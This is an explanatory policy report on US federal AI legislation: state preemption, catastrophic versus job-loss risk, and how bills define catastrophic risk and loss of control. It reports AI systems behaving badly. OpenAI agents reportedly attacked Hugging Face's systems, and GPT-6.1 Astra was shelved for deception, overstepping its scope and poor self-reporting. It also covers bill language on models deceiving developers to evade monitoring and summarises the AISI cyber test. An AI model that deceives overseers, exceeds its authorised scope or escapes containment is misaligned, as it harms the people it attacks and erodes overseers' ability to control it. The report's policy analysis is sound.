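# Catastrophic Risk, Job Loss and State Preemption in US Federal AI Legislation

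## What the dispute is about and where the law stands

The United States has no general federal law on the most capable AI systems, which lawmakers call frontier models. Laws usually define these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier models, and members of Congress from both parties have drafted national ones. They disagree about whether a national law should cover catastrophes that an AI model causes or helps to cause, job losses across the economy, or both. They also disagree about whether it should preempt, or override, state laws.

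A person can support a bill's safety rules and still oppose its preemption of state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act, a draft that two House members released in June 2026, the best federal safety framework for frontier models yet proposed. Bullock still judged the draft harmful on balance as written, because it preempted state laws too broadly. Congress could also block state AI regulation without writing federal rules. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban of that kind, known as the moratorium, by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the June draft with state laws.

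### How a federal law displaces a state law

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow them. When a state law conflicts with a valid federal statute, courts do not enforce the state law. A federal agency can also preempt state law by regulation if a statute authorizes it to, but a president cannot do so just by announcing a policy. In March 2026 the White House published a National Policy Framework listing kinds of AI regulation that it wanted to bar states from adopting, but the framework has no legal force. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes it, in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, as a non-binding list of recommendations to Congress.

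Courts recognize three forms of preemption. Express preemption applies when a federal statute explicitly overrides state law. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 forbids states to enforce laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for the states. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for failing to carry federal immigration papers because Congress had occupied the field of alien registration. Conflict preemption applies when a person cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court barred state-law claims that makers of generic drugs should have strengthened their warning labels, because federal rules required those labels to match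 the brand-name versions.

Most of the argument in Congress concerns express preemption, because lawmakers choose the words that determine its reach. The June draft would stop states from adopting, keeping or enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released in March 2026 would restrict states much less. By CSET's reading, it would displace state AI laws only to the extent that they conflict with its own protections, which is close to what courts would do anyway. A bill with no preemption clause would still displace some state laws, because field and conflict preemption do not need one. Sponsors who want state laws to survive therefore have good reason to say so in the text.

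### Floors, ceilings, savings clauses and sunsets

A federal floor is a national minimum that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage works this way, and many states set a higher one. A federal ceiling is a national rule that states may not exceed or add to. For example, the Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from imposing slaughterhouse requirements that go beyond the federal ones or differ from them.

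Whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling would affect how quickly AI developers must report safety incidents. New York gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while the June draft would allow 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If Congress enacted the draft's deadline as a floor, developers would still have to report to New York within 72 hours. As a ceiling, it would override New York's rule, and developers would usually have 15 days nationwide.

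A federal ceiling on state AI rules would not necessarily reduce protection overall. Most states have no frontier AI law, so even a modest national rule would give their residents protection they lack now. The gain is probably smaller than it looks, though, because when a developer publishes a safety plan to comply with California law, people in every state can read it.

"Floor" and "ceiling" have become political labels. When Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced their SAFE AI Act in November, Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A coalition also asked Senate leaders for a floor, in a letter published in September by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, another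 advocacy group, complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Haworth added that the draft traded away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection. The draft's text doesn't fully support that second charge, because its ceiling applies to the development of models and leaves many laws on their use in place.

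A savings clause lists the state laws that a preemption clause does not touch. Such clauses are common outside AI. The federal statute on employee benefits preempts state laws that relate to benefit plans but saves state laws that regulate insurance, and courts have spent decades working out which laws are preempted and which are saved. The June draft would save laws of general applicability, such as those against fraud, which apply whether or not anyone used AI. It would also save laws on what happens after a developer releases a model. Some state laws fit neither description neatly. The Future of Privacy Forum judges that a rule about how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but that a rule forcing a company to change how it trains the chatbot might not.

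The June draft put a three-year sunset on its preemption clause. Unless Congress renewed the clause, it would expire and states would recover their authority over model development. Congress can extend such provisions, as it did after barring states in 1998 from taxing internet access for three years. It extended that bar several times and made it permanent in 2016.

### Catastrophic risk and economic-scale risk

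In most US bills, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that an AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, lists the dangers that the state bills cover. All the bills include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with minimal human control. Most also include loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user.

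The state laws also require that the deaths or damage come from a single incident. The June draft left out this requirement, so a series of smaller accidents might count under it. Mass unemployment still would not, because a lost job is neither an injury nor property damage.

Economic-scale risk is harm that spreads through the whole economy without any one incident behind it, and the main example is large-scale job displacement. It differs from catastrophe in how the harm comes about, not in size. If 20,000 people lose jobs that pay $50,000 a year and find no other work, they lose $1 billion in wages within twelve months, as much as the property-damage threshold in the bills. But this loss comes from thousands of employers each making a lawful decision to buy software and hire fewer people. The model works as its developer intended, so there is no accident to report and no failed safety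 plan.

Rules on catastrophic risk therefore apply to a handful of developers and are meant to prevent an event, while rules on job loss apply mostly to employers or the government and are meant to measure or soften the damage. The June draft contains both kinds. Large developers would have to publish safety plans and submit to outside audits. Employers would have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a "substantial factor", with an estimate of the share of job losses due to AI.

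Politicians often mention catastrophic risk and job loss together. Both risks grow out of the same advance in AI ability. A model that can finish a day of programming without supervision can replace some programmers and do much of the work of breaking into a computer network. Large legislative packages also cover both risks. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, by Samp, Tobey and colleagues, describes the June draft as a 269-page document covering workforce effects, oversight of frontier developers and national uniformity.

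Preemption also links catastrophic risk and job loss, because the scope of a preemption clause matters to anyone concerned about either one. Connecticut now requires employers that file mass-layoff notices to tell the state whether the layoffs relate to their use of AI. A federal clause overriding every state law that regulates AI could eliminate a requirement like this, even if the federal statute didn't mention jobs.

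In this debate, "economic" risks can include catastrophic incidents as well as job loss. In September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ten House members wrote to their chamber's leaders. They warned of "profound implications for economic and national security", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The dangers they named were threats to critical infrastructure and the financial system. An attack that shuts down payments does economic harm, but it belongs with the catastrophic risks because it is a single incident with a culprit or a faulty system behind it. By contrast, the White House framework has a section on preparing workers for AI, but CSET notes that frontier risks are not a major focus.

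### From discussion draft to enacted law

News reports use the word "bill" for texts at very different stages of the legislative process. The earliest public stage is often an outline or a discussion draft. Mitchell (2026) explains in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* that a discussion draft is meant to draw comments from lawmakers and experts before anyone formally introduces it. It has no number, and no committee has to consider it.

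A single member of Congress can introduce a bill, which then gets a number and goes to a committee, so introduction is little evidence of support. The GUARDRAILS Act, a Senate bill to cancel President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, went to the Commerce Committee on March 26, 2026, the day it was introduced. Legisletter's *GUARDRAILS Act* page shows no later action.

The committee may then hold a markup, a meeting where members debate and amend the text and vote on whether to report it to the full chamber. Most bills never get that far, and a reported bill can still wait indefinitely for a vote. The ten House members pointed out in September that committees had already reported dozens of bipartisan AI bills. A bill can preempt state law only once it becomes law itself. For that, it must pass the House and the Senate in identical form, and the president must then sign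 it or leave it unsigned for ten days, excluding Sundays, while Congress is in session. If the president vetoes it, it becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the veto.

### Events from July 2025 to December 2026

- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99–1 to strip the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs an executive order that, as CSIS describes it, creates a task force to challenge state AI laws and outlines possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones.
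- March 20, 2026: The White House publishes its National Policy Framework and urges Congress to preempt state regulation of AI development.
- June 4, 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, release the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft.
- July 23, 2026: Obernolte introduces the narrower FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the cosponsors, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
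- September 2026: Senators negotiate a bill that would make developers take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm, but the talks stall.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win control of both chambers of the next Congress.
- November 19, 2026: Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer publish an outline of the SAFE AI Act.
- December 2, 2026: The same three members release the act's text as a discussion draft, according to a Beyer news release carried by Targeted News Service.

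The preemption proposals became narrower over time. The moratorium would have covered most state regulation of AI, while the June draft covered only laws on model development. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers only the catastrophic-risk issues the bill addresses, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause leaves state authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement intact. Trahan proposed further revisions in November.

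*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm), let the federal government block unsafe models, and preempt state AI laws.

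By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these proposals, and the federal government was relying on voluntary arrangements and existing powers. An executive order in June 2026 set up a scheme for developers to voluntarily give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. CSIS reports that on June 12 the government also issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

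The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill not enacted by then, including the FRONTIER Act, lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats plan many new bills on AI and data centers for the next Congress, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). In the House, two Democrats and a Republican are also starting a caucus on AI safety, which Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes as the first to focus on the risks of advanced systems. Trump will still be able to veto bills, and McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from his administration, which has favored a hands-off policy.

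## Should a national law cover catastrophic risk?

Supporters of a national law on catastrophic risk have to show that it would achieve something that three state laws and a handful of voluntary agreements do not. Their argument usually rests on four premises:

1. Harm from a frontier model would cross state lines.
2. Developers would not bear the full cost of a catastrophe, so they have too little reason to prevent one.
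3. Only the federal government has the classified knowledge, testing capacity and rulemaking staff to oversee these models.
4. That capacity takes years to build, so Congress should start before the country needs it.

Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, focused mainly on federal capacity in July 2026. AI might have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the government may have to regulate heavily, and federal agencies would almost certainly have to do it. They could not acquire the expertise in days or even months, so Bullock wants them to start now. This argument doesn't require predicting a catastrophe. Suppose an agency needs three years to become competent, and there is a 20% chance that models become very dangerous in that time. If Congress waits for proof, it accepts a 20% chance that the agency won't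 be ready when they do.

### How well the premises hold

Harm from AI could easily cross state lines. Someone in Ohio could use a California company's model, running on servers in Texas, to attack a hospital in Georgia. Georgia has no practical way to supervise the developer, but California does, and its law can protect people in other states. Knapp (2026), of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, argues in *Congress needs an AI framework now* that California, New York and Illinois are in effect setting a national standard. But people in Georgia can't vote in California, so if its legislature relaxed the law, they would lose protection without having a say.

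The premise about costs is strongest for the largest disasters. When US agencies assess regulations, they commonly value preventing one death at about $13 million. By that measure, a pathogen that killed a million people would do $13 trillion of harm, far more than any AI developer could pay. The victims would bear the rest, so the developer has no financial reason to guard against that part of the loss. The premise is much weaker at the low end of the legal definition, where fifty deaths come to $650 million. A large developer could pay that, so the threat of lawsuits gives it a financial reason to be careful.

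The claim that only the federal government can check AI models for catastrophic risks is partly true. Nuclear weapon design information is classified, so a state inspector without a clearance can't check whether a model's answers reveal it. Other testing depends less on the federal government. A British agency, with help from an American security company, ran the most striking public test of 2026.

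Bullock's best evidence is that states have limited power to write rules for AI developers. Illinois requires audits of frontier developers but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules. Developers pay their own auditors, so auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient. The June draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, license auditors and set minimum requirements for their work. California has a similar problem with safety plans. Bullock says that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with the state's law by publishing a cursory plan, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. New York's law gives a state financial regulator some rulemaking power, but Bullock doubts that it could match the Commerce Department's rigor.

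Expertise takes time to build. Even with a specialist team already in place, the British agency needed five months to design, build and secure a single test network. When the US government wanted to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June, it had to improvise with export controls.

Yet Congress could pay for expertise without regulating anyone. The June draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, and Congress could enact that provision without the rest of the draft. The capacity argument therefore supports hiring more than it supports any particular duty on developers. To justify duties as well, supporters need to argue that an agency learns to regulate mainly by regulating, or that developers won't volunteer what it needs to know.

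A capable agency also needs leaders who want to use it. Bullock concedes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. But Bullock argues that a legal structure would still be worth having, because later officials could use it if the danger became more obvious.

### The break-in test of December 2026

On December 1 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest such test to date. Unlike in earlier tests, AISI did not deliberately leave a weak route for models to find.

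*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the design. The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Each model started on one computer connected to the network, without login credentials. It had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research computers, which would give it control of them. AISI gave the models that goal and no further help.

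| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |

Besides applying known techniques, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defenses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. Progress was also fast. The first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had done so only in April.

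Every frontier bill lists cyberattacks among its catastrophic risks, and this test shows that a model can carry out the break-in stage of one without human help. At the median cost, $168,000 would pay for a thousand attempts. But an attacker who breaks in must still do much more to cause $1 billion in damage. The test network had automated defenses but no security staff to notice and respond to the intruder. It was small, with no cloud systems or real users, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections for passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they began with better access than AISI intended. The test doesn't show whether the models could have escaped detection in a real company, or done serious harm once inside.

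AISI's test is evidence about misuse rather than loss of control, because the models pursued the goal that AISI had set them. The most important caveat is that AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards off, whereas an ordinary customer gets a model that should refuse such work. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own risk scale. The company and its would-be regulators therefore agree that the ability is dangerous, but they may disagree about who should decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

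Safeguards also protect people only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, can try to remove its safeguards. In 2025, AISI found that downloadable models trailed the frontier in cyber ability by six to ten months, and it has since measured narrower gaps. It warns that those measurements don't predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps. If they do, and the lag is again six to ten months, a downloadable equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, would arrive between March and July 2027. A US law could do little about such a model if a foreign company released it, but it could give defenders early warning by requiring American developers to disclose what their models can do.

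### The model that OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain also said it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and the other of whether it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

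This case bears more directly on loss of control than the break-in test does. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI expected the new model to be much better at working without human assistance. A more capable model was therefore less likely to follow its instructions, a combination that worries people who study loss of control. But the tests found bad behavior inside a company, and no harm to anyone outside it was reported. A model can also do worse than its predecessor and still behave well most of the time. The episode shows that a more capable model isn't necessarily more obedient, but it provides little evidence of how likely a disaster is.

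OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 without a federal law requiring it to, which is also evidence that a developer can restrain itself. The company had also delayed GPT-6 Astra in August after finding critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). But both delays were short. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and OpenAI published the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. We don't know whether a developer would hold a model back for a year while its rivals sold something similar.

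### Are existing agencies and voluntary testing enough?

In March 2026, the Trump administration took the position that existing agencies could handle catastrophic risk. According to CSET, the administration's National Policy Framework does little more on frontier risk than ask appropriate agencies to understand and plan for possible national security concerns. The framework also recommends that existing authorities govern AI sector by sector. It proposes no safety plans, incident reports or audits for frontier developers.

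The framework appeared a few weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. After the announcement, the White House briefly considered requiring government review of models before release. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". Trump's June executive order contained a much milder, voluntary scheme, headed by the National Security Agency, to evaluate models' hacking abilities. Another voluntary accord followed in late September.

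An advantage of voluntary testing is that a company may be more open with an agency that cannot punish it. In aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential program run by NASA, and the regulator gives them some protection from penalties in return. But aviation also has compulsory accident reports and licensing, so this precedent supports using voluntary reporting alongside legal duties rather than in place of them.

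Leading developers already do a good deal of safety work that no law requires. OpenAI says its staff could not use GPT-6 Astra until the model passed an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. In September David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar" and still an adviser to the president, argued that developers were responsible for making their technology safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

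But a voluntary system depends on its least careful developer. CSIS lists five developers with CAISI testing agreements, and Meta is not among them. A developer that has signed can stop cooperating when a test threatens a profitable release, which is when the public most needs the result. Knapp also complains that developers lack clear legal obligations and federal agencies lack formal direction.

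Even dangerous tests of AI models have no settled rules. In August OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the public internet during outside evaluations with reduced safeguards. In one case AISI had deliberately allowed access so that the models could find their own tools. In response, OpenAI called for better standards for testing environments. A national law could set such standards, although a written agreement between developers and testers might work nearly as well.

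The administration's framework recommends that federal agencies have the technical ability to understand and reduce national security risks from frontier AI, and CSET suggests that both parties might support this. The disagreement is therefore more about whether developers should have legal duties than about whether the government should employ people who understand their models.

### Can the law wait for harm?

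Sacks also thinks the danger is overstated, telling CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic". Instead of requiring government approval, he would rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a defective product can sue its maker (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Lawsuits are appealing when a danger is speculative because they cost little until someone gets hurt and don't require officials to guess which harms will occur.

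The White House framework is hard to reconcile with favoring lawsuits over regulation, because it could block some of those lawsuits. Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and the framework asks Congress to stop states from holding AI developers liable when someone else uses their models unlawfully. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, the hospital might then have no state-law claim against the developer. Trump's December 2025 order had assigned the drafting of the recommendations partly to the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, the post that Sacks then held.

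The European Union is using both liability and regulation. Strict product-liability rules take effect there on December 9, and it already has an AI Act that covers more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law.

Waiting for harm before regulating works well when the first accidents are small. Car safety improved that way, as each decade's crashes showed engineers and legislators what to fix. It works badly if the first serious accident is a pandemic, because court-ordered compensation can't undo the deaths. Waiting is also harder when AI progresses quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded on every attempt it finished. AISI cautions that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Even so, Congress can't respond to a new ability within two months unless it has already given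 an agency the power to act.

Sacks also argues that developers who fear their own technology can simply slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents this argument sympathetically. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can do this. But a developer that slows down alone may only lose customers to one that doesn't, leaving the public no safer. Rivals that agreed to slow down together could face antitrust claims. A law that applied to every large American developer would avoid both problems inside the country, but it wouldn't address competition from China.

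### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of this after Amodei called in November for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous training. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a September opinion piece in The Patriot Post, led with a demand that AI companies stop asking for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

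The worry is reasonable because compliance has fixed costs. If audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, they would take 0.05% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but a quarter of the budget for a startup with $20 million. A large company might welcome these requirements even if they did nothing for safety.

Whether this would happen depends mostly on which companies a law covers. A training run of 10^26 operations probably costs about $100 million in rented computing, which few startups can afford. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill by Anthropic that set the threshold at 10^25, a tenth as high. Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would eventually sweep in "most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). That prediction is plausible,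 because computing gets cheaper and a fixed threshold therefore covers smaller companies each year. Congress could address this by raising the threshold over time or exempting companies with low revenue, which might satisfy Sacks on this point.

Companies can also capture a law by weakening it, and the history of state legislation that CSIS describes looks more like this. California's first frontier bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Industry pushed back, the governor vetoed the bill, and no later state bill in CSIS's comparison revived the requirement. New York's legislature dropped mandatory outside evaluations after fierce opposition. Anthropic's model framework was among the lightest that CSIS examined, and the only one without security measures to protect model weights. The laws that passed mostly resemble large developers' existing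 practices, so they are unlikely to burden rivals much, but they may also do less for safety than their sponsors first intended.

Some critics on the left fear regulatory capture but still want regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump foolish for denying that AI needs rules, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them. The evidence seems to favor this view. Leaving frontier models unregulated would also suit some large companies and make the public depend entirely on their judgment.

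### Could an early law fix the wrong standards?

A law that Congress wrote in 2026 might soon be out of date. AISI expected the Zero Energy test to stay difficult for some time, but two models beat it the first time the institute used it. If Congress had made that test the legal standard for a dangerous model, it would have stopped distinguishing between the best models almost at once.

Congress can reduce this problem by writing general duties into the statute and letting an agency update the details. The June draft does this by letting the Commerce Department set the minimum quality of safety plans. But Bullock notes that courts have become skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into general language, so Congress would have to be explicit about what the agency may require.

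Preemption makes premature standards much more dangerous. Bullock worries that the June draft could lock in a 2026 framework that later proves inadequate, because states have passed AI laws far more easily than Congress has. If a federal rule turned out to be too weak, California could pass a stronger one the next year, unless a federal ceiling forced everyone to wait for Congress. Some supporters of a national law still see the ceiling as its main benefit. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state law.

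### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts. If a law cost $500 million a year and a catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm, the law would break even if it cut the yearly chance of that catastrophe by half a percentage point. Nobody has measured whether audits and safety plans would have an effect that large. The 2026 tests of what models can do make the danger more credible, but they don't measure how much a law would reduce it. Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. For example, if a developer kept a profitable model off the market for a year because it failed a safety test, the argument for relying on voluntary restraint would look much stronger.

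People who agreed on every figure could still disagree about the law because their values differ. Homeowners buy fire insurance even though, on average, they pay more than they get back. Someone who wants the same kind of protection against mass death will accept a law that costs more than its expected benefit, while someone who cares more about the medicines and products that regulation might delay will not. People could also disagree about whether a private company should be allowed to decide how much risk to impose on people who never agreed to it.

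Distrust of government, usually a reason to oppose a new law, can also be a reason to support one on catastrophic risk. Bullock points out that without legislation, the executive branch will deal with dangerous models case by case, as it did with Fable 5, when Anthropic got no due process. A statute would give officials more power over developers, but it could also limit that power and let a company challenge a decision in court.

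## How bills define catastrophic risk and whom they cover

How much power a federal law would give officials, and over which companies, depends first on its definitions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte introduced it in July, closely follows California's law. The two definitions of catastrophic risk open with almost the same words, as the copy of the California statute on CounselStack, a legal database, shows. Under the bill, a danger is a catastrophic risk only if it meets all four of these conditions:

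1. It is "foreseeable and material".
2. The developer's work on a frontier model would "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.
3. The harm would arise from a single incident.
4. In that incident, the model would give someone help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

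The bill specifies precisely how large the harm must be but not how likely. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of helping to start a pandemic that kills a million people. That averages 100 deaths a year, but lawyers could argue either way about whether such a small chance is "material". Developers would make that judgment first, and auditors, regulators and courts could then dispute it.

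The definition covers harm even when the model is only one of the causes. It also covers dangers that arise before release, because it applies to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. That includes a model that only employees use, or one that a thief could copy from the company's servers.

Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would meet the casualty threshold. Deaths and property damage are not combined, so an attack that killed 40 people, injured nobody else and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold. Property can be intangible, but a fall in share values doesn't count toward the $1 billion threshold, however large it is. Lost sales are harder to classify, because a cyberattack that closed shops for a week could cost billions without damaging anything the shops owned.

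A high death toll doesn't meet the definition without one of the listed kinds of conduct. If a man asked a chatbot for the best route and then drove a truck into a crowd, killing 60 people, the case wouldn't qualify because the model would not have supplied a listed weapon, committed a crime by itself or escaped anyone's control.

The bill also excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that people can already find, in substantially similar form, somewhere other than in an AI model, so a developer can't excuse its model because a rival's model gives the same answers. This exclusion is hard to apply when a model combines many scattered public facts into a plan that nobody had published. The second is risk from lawful federal government activity, which would include lawful military uses. The third is risk of harm from a model combined with other software, if the model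 did not materially contribute to the harm.

### What counts as loss of control

The FRONTIER Act distinguishes between a model committing crimes without human oversight and a model evading control. A model that empties strangers' bank accounts unsupervised, because a criminal told it to, is still following its user's instructions. A model that copies itself to an outside server against its developer's instructions has evaded control, even if it has stolen nothing. Either could create a catastrophic risk, but only if the expected harm is large enough.

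The bill sets a much lower threshold for the critical safety incidents that developers must report. These include "loss of control of such model", with no minimum harm. If AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company's computers, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face, their developer would probably have to report it even if the damage was only a few thousand dollars. The bill never defines loss of control, however, so a developer could argue that agents which pursued the goal it had set them, by means it hadn't expected, were still under its control.

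After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had helped release the June draft, sought to amend the FRONTIER Act to include language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A definition of loss of control would be useful in any such amendment.

The June draft also made loss of control reportable even if it caused no harm. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that state laws generally require harm. But the draft omitted one kind of incident that the state laws include, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The FRONTIER Act restored it, but only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. The second condition seems sensible, because without it the developers that looked hardest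 for deception would have the most to report.

### One incident or many

The June draft left out the single-incident condition, so it covered harm that builds up over many incidents, but it could also cover harm that few people would call catastrophic. If 100 million people use a model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of suffering a serious injury to which the model contributes, that makes 100 injuries a year, twice the threshold. The draft would still not treat every such product as a catastrophic risk if, as the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison suggests, it kept the state laws' requirement of weapons assistance, unsupervised crime or loss of control.

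The condition matters more for loss of control. A model that had escaped its developer's control might commit many small thefts instead of one large one, especially if small thefts were less likely to get it caught. Under the FRONTIER Act, those thefts might never add up to a catastrophic risk, however long they went on.

The bill also doesn't define what counts as a single incident. If a group of AI agents stole $6,000 from each of 200,000 people over a weekend, the total would be $1.2 billion, and a court would have to decide whether this was one incident or 200,000. Large insurance payouts have depended on a similar question. After the September 11 attacks, the World Trade Center's leaseholder and its insurers fought over whether the two plane strikes were one "occurrence" or two. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, whose policies varied in wording.

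### The narrower scope of the Senate talks

The Senate negotiators published no text in September, so their definition is known only from descriptions. Stan reported that Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, described the subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Taken literally, this leaves out chemical weapons, cyberattacks and most scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. It would cover an escaped model that helped someone build a pathogen but not one that shut down a power grid.

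But a social media post isn't a statutory definition, and other negotiators used broader language. In *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, Rozen (2026) quotes Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on "the greatest risks posed by AI models". Rozen could not determine what precautions would count as "reasonable" under the proposed duty of care.

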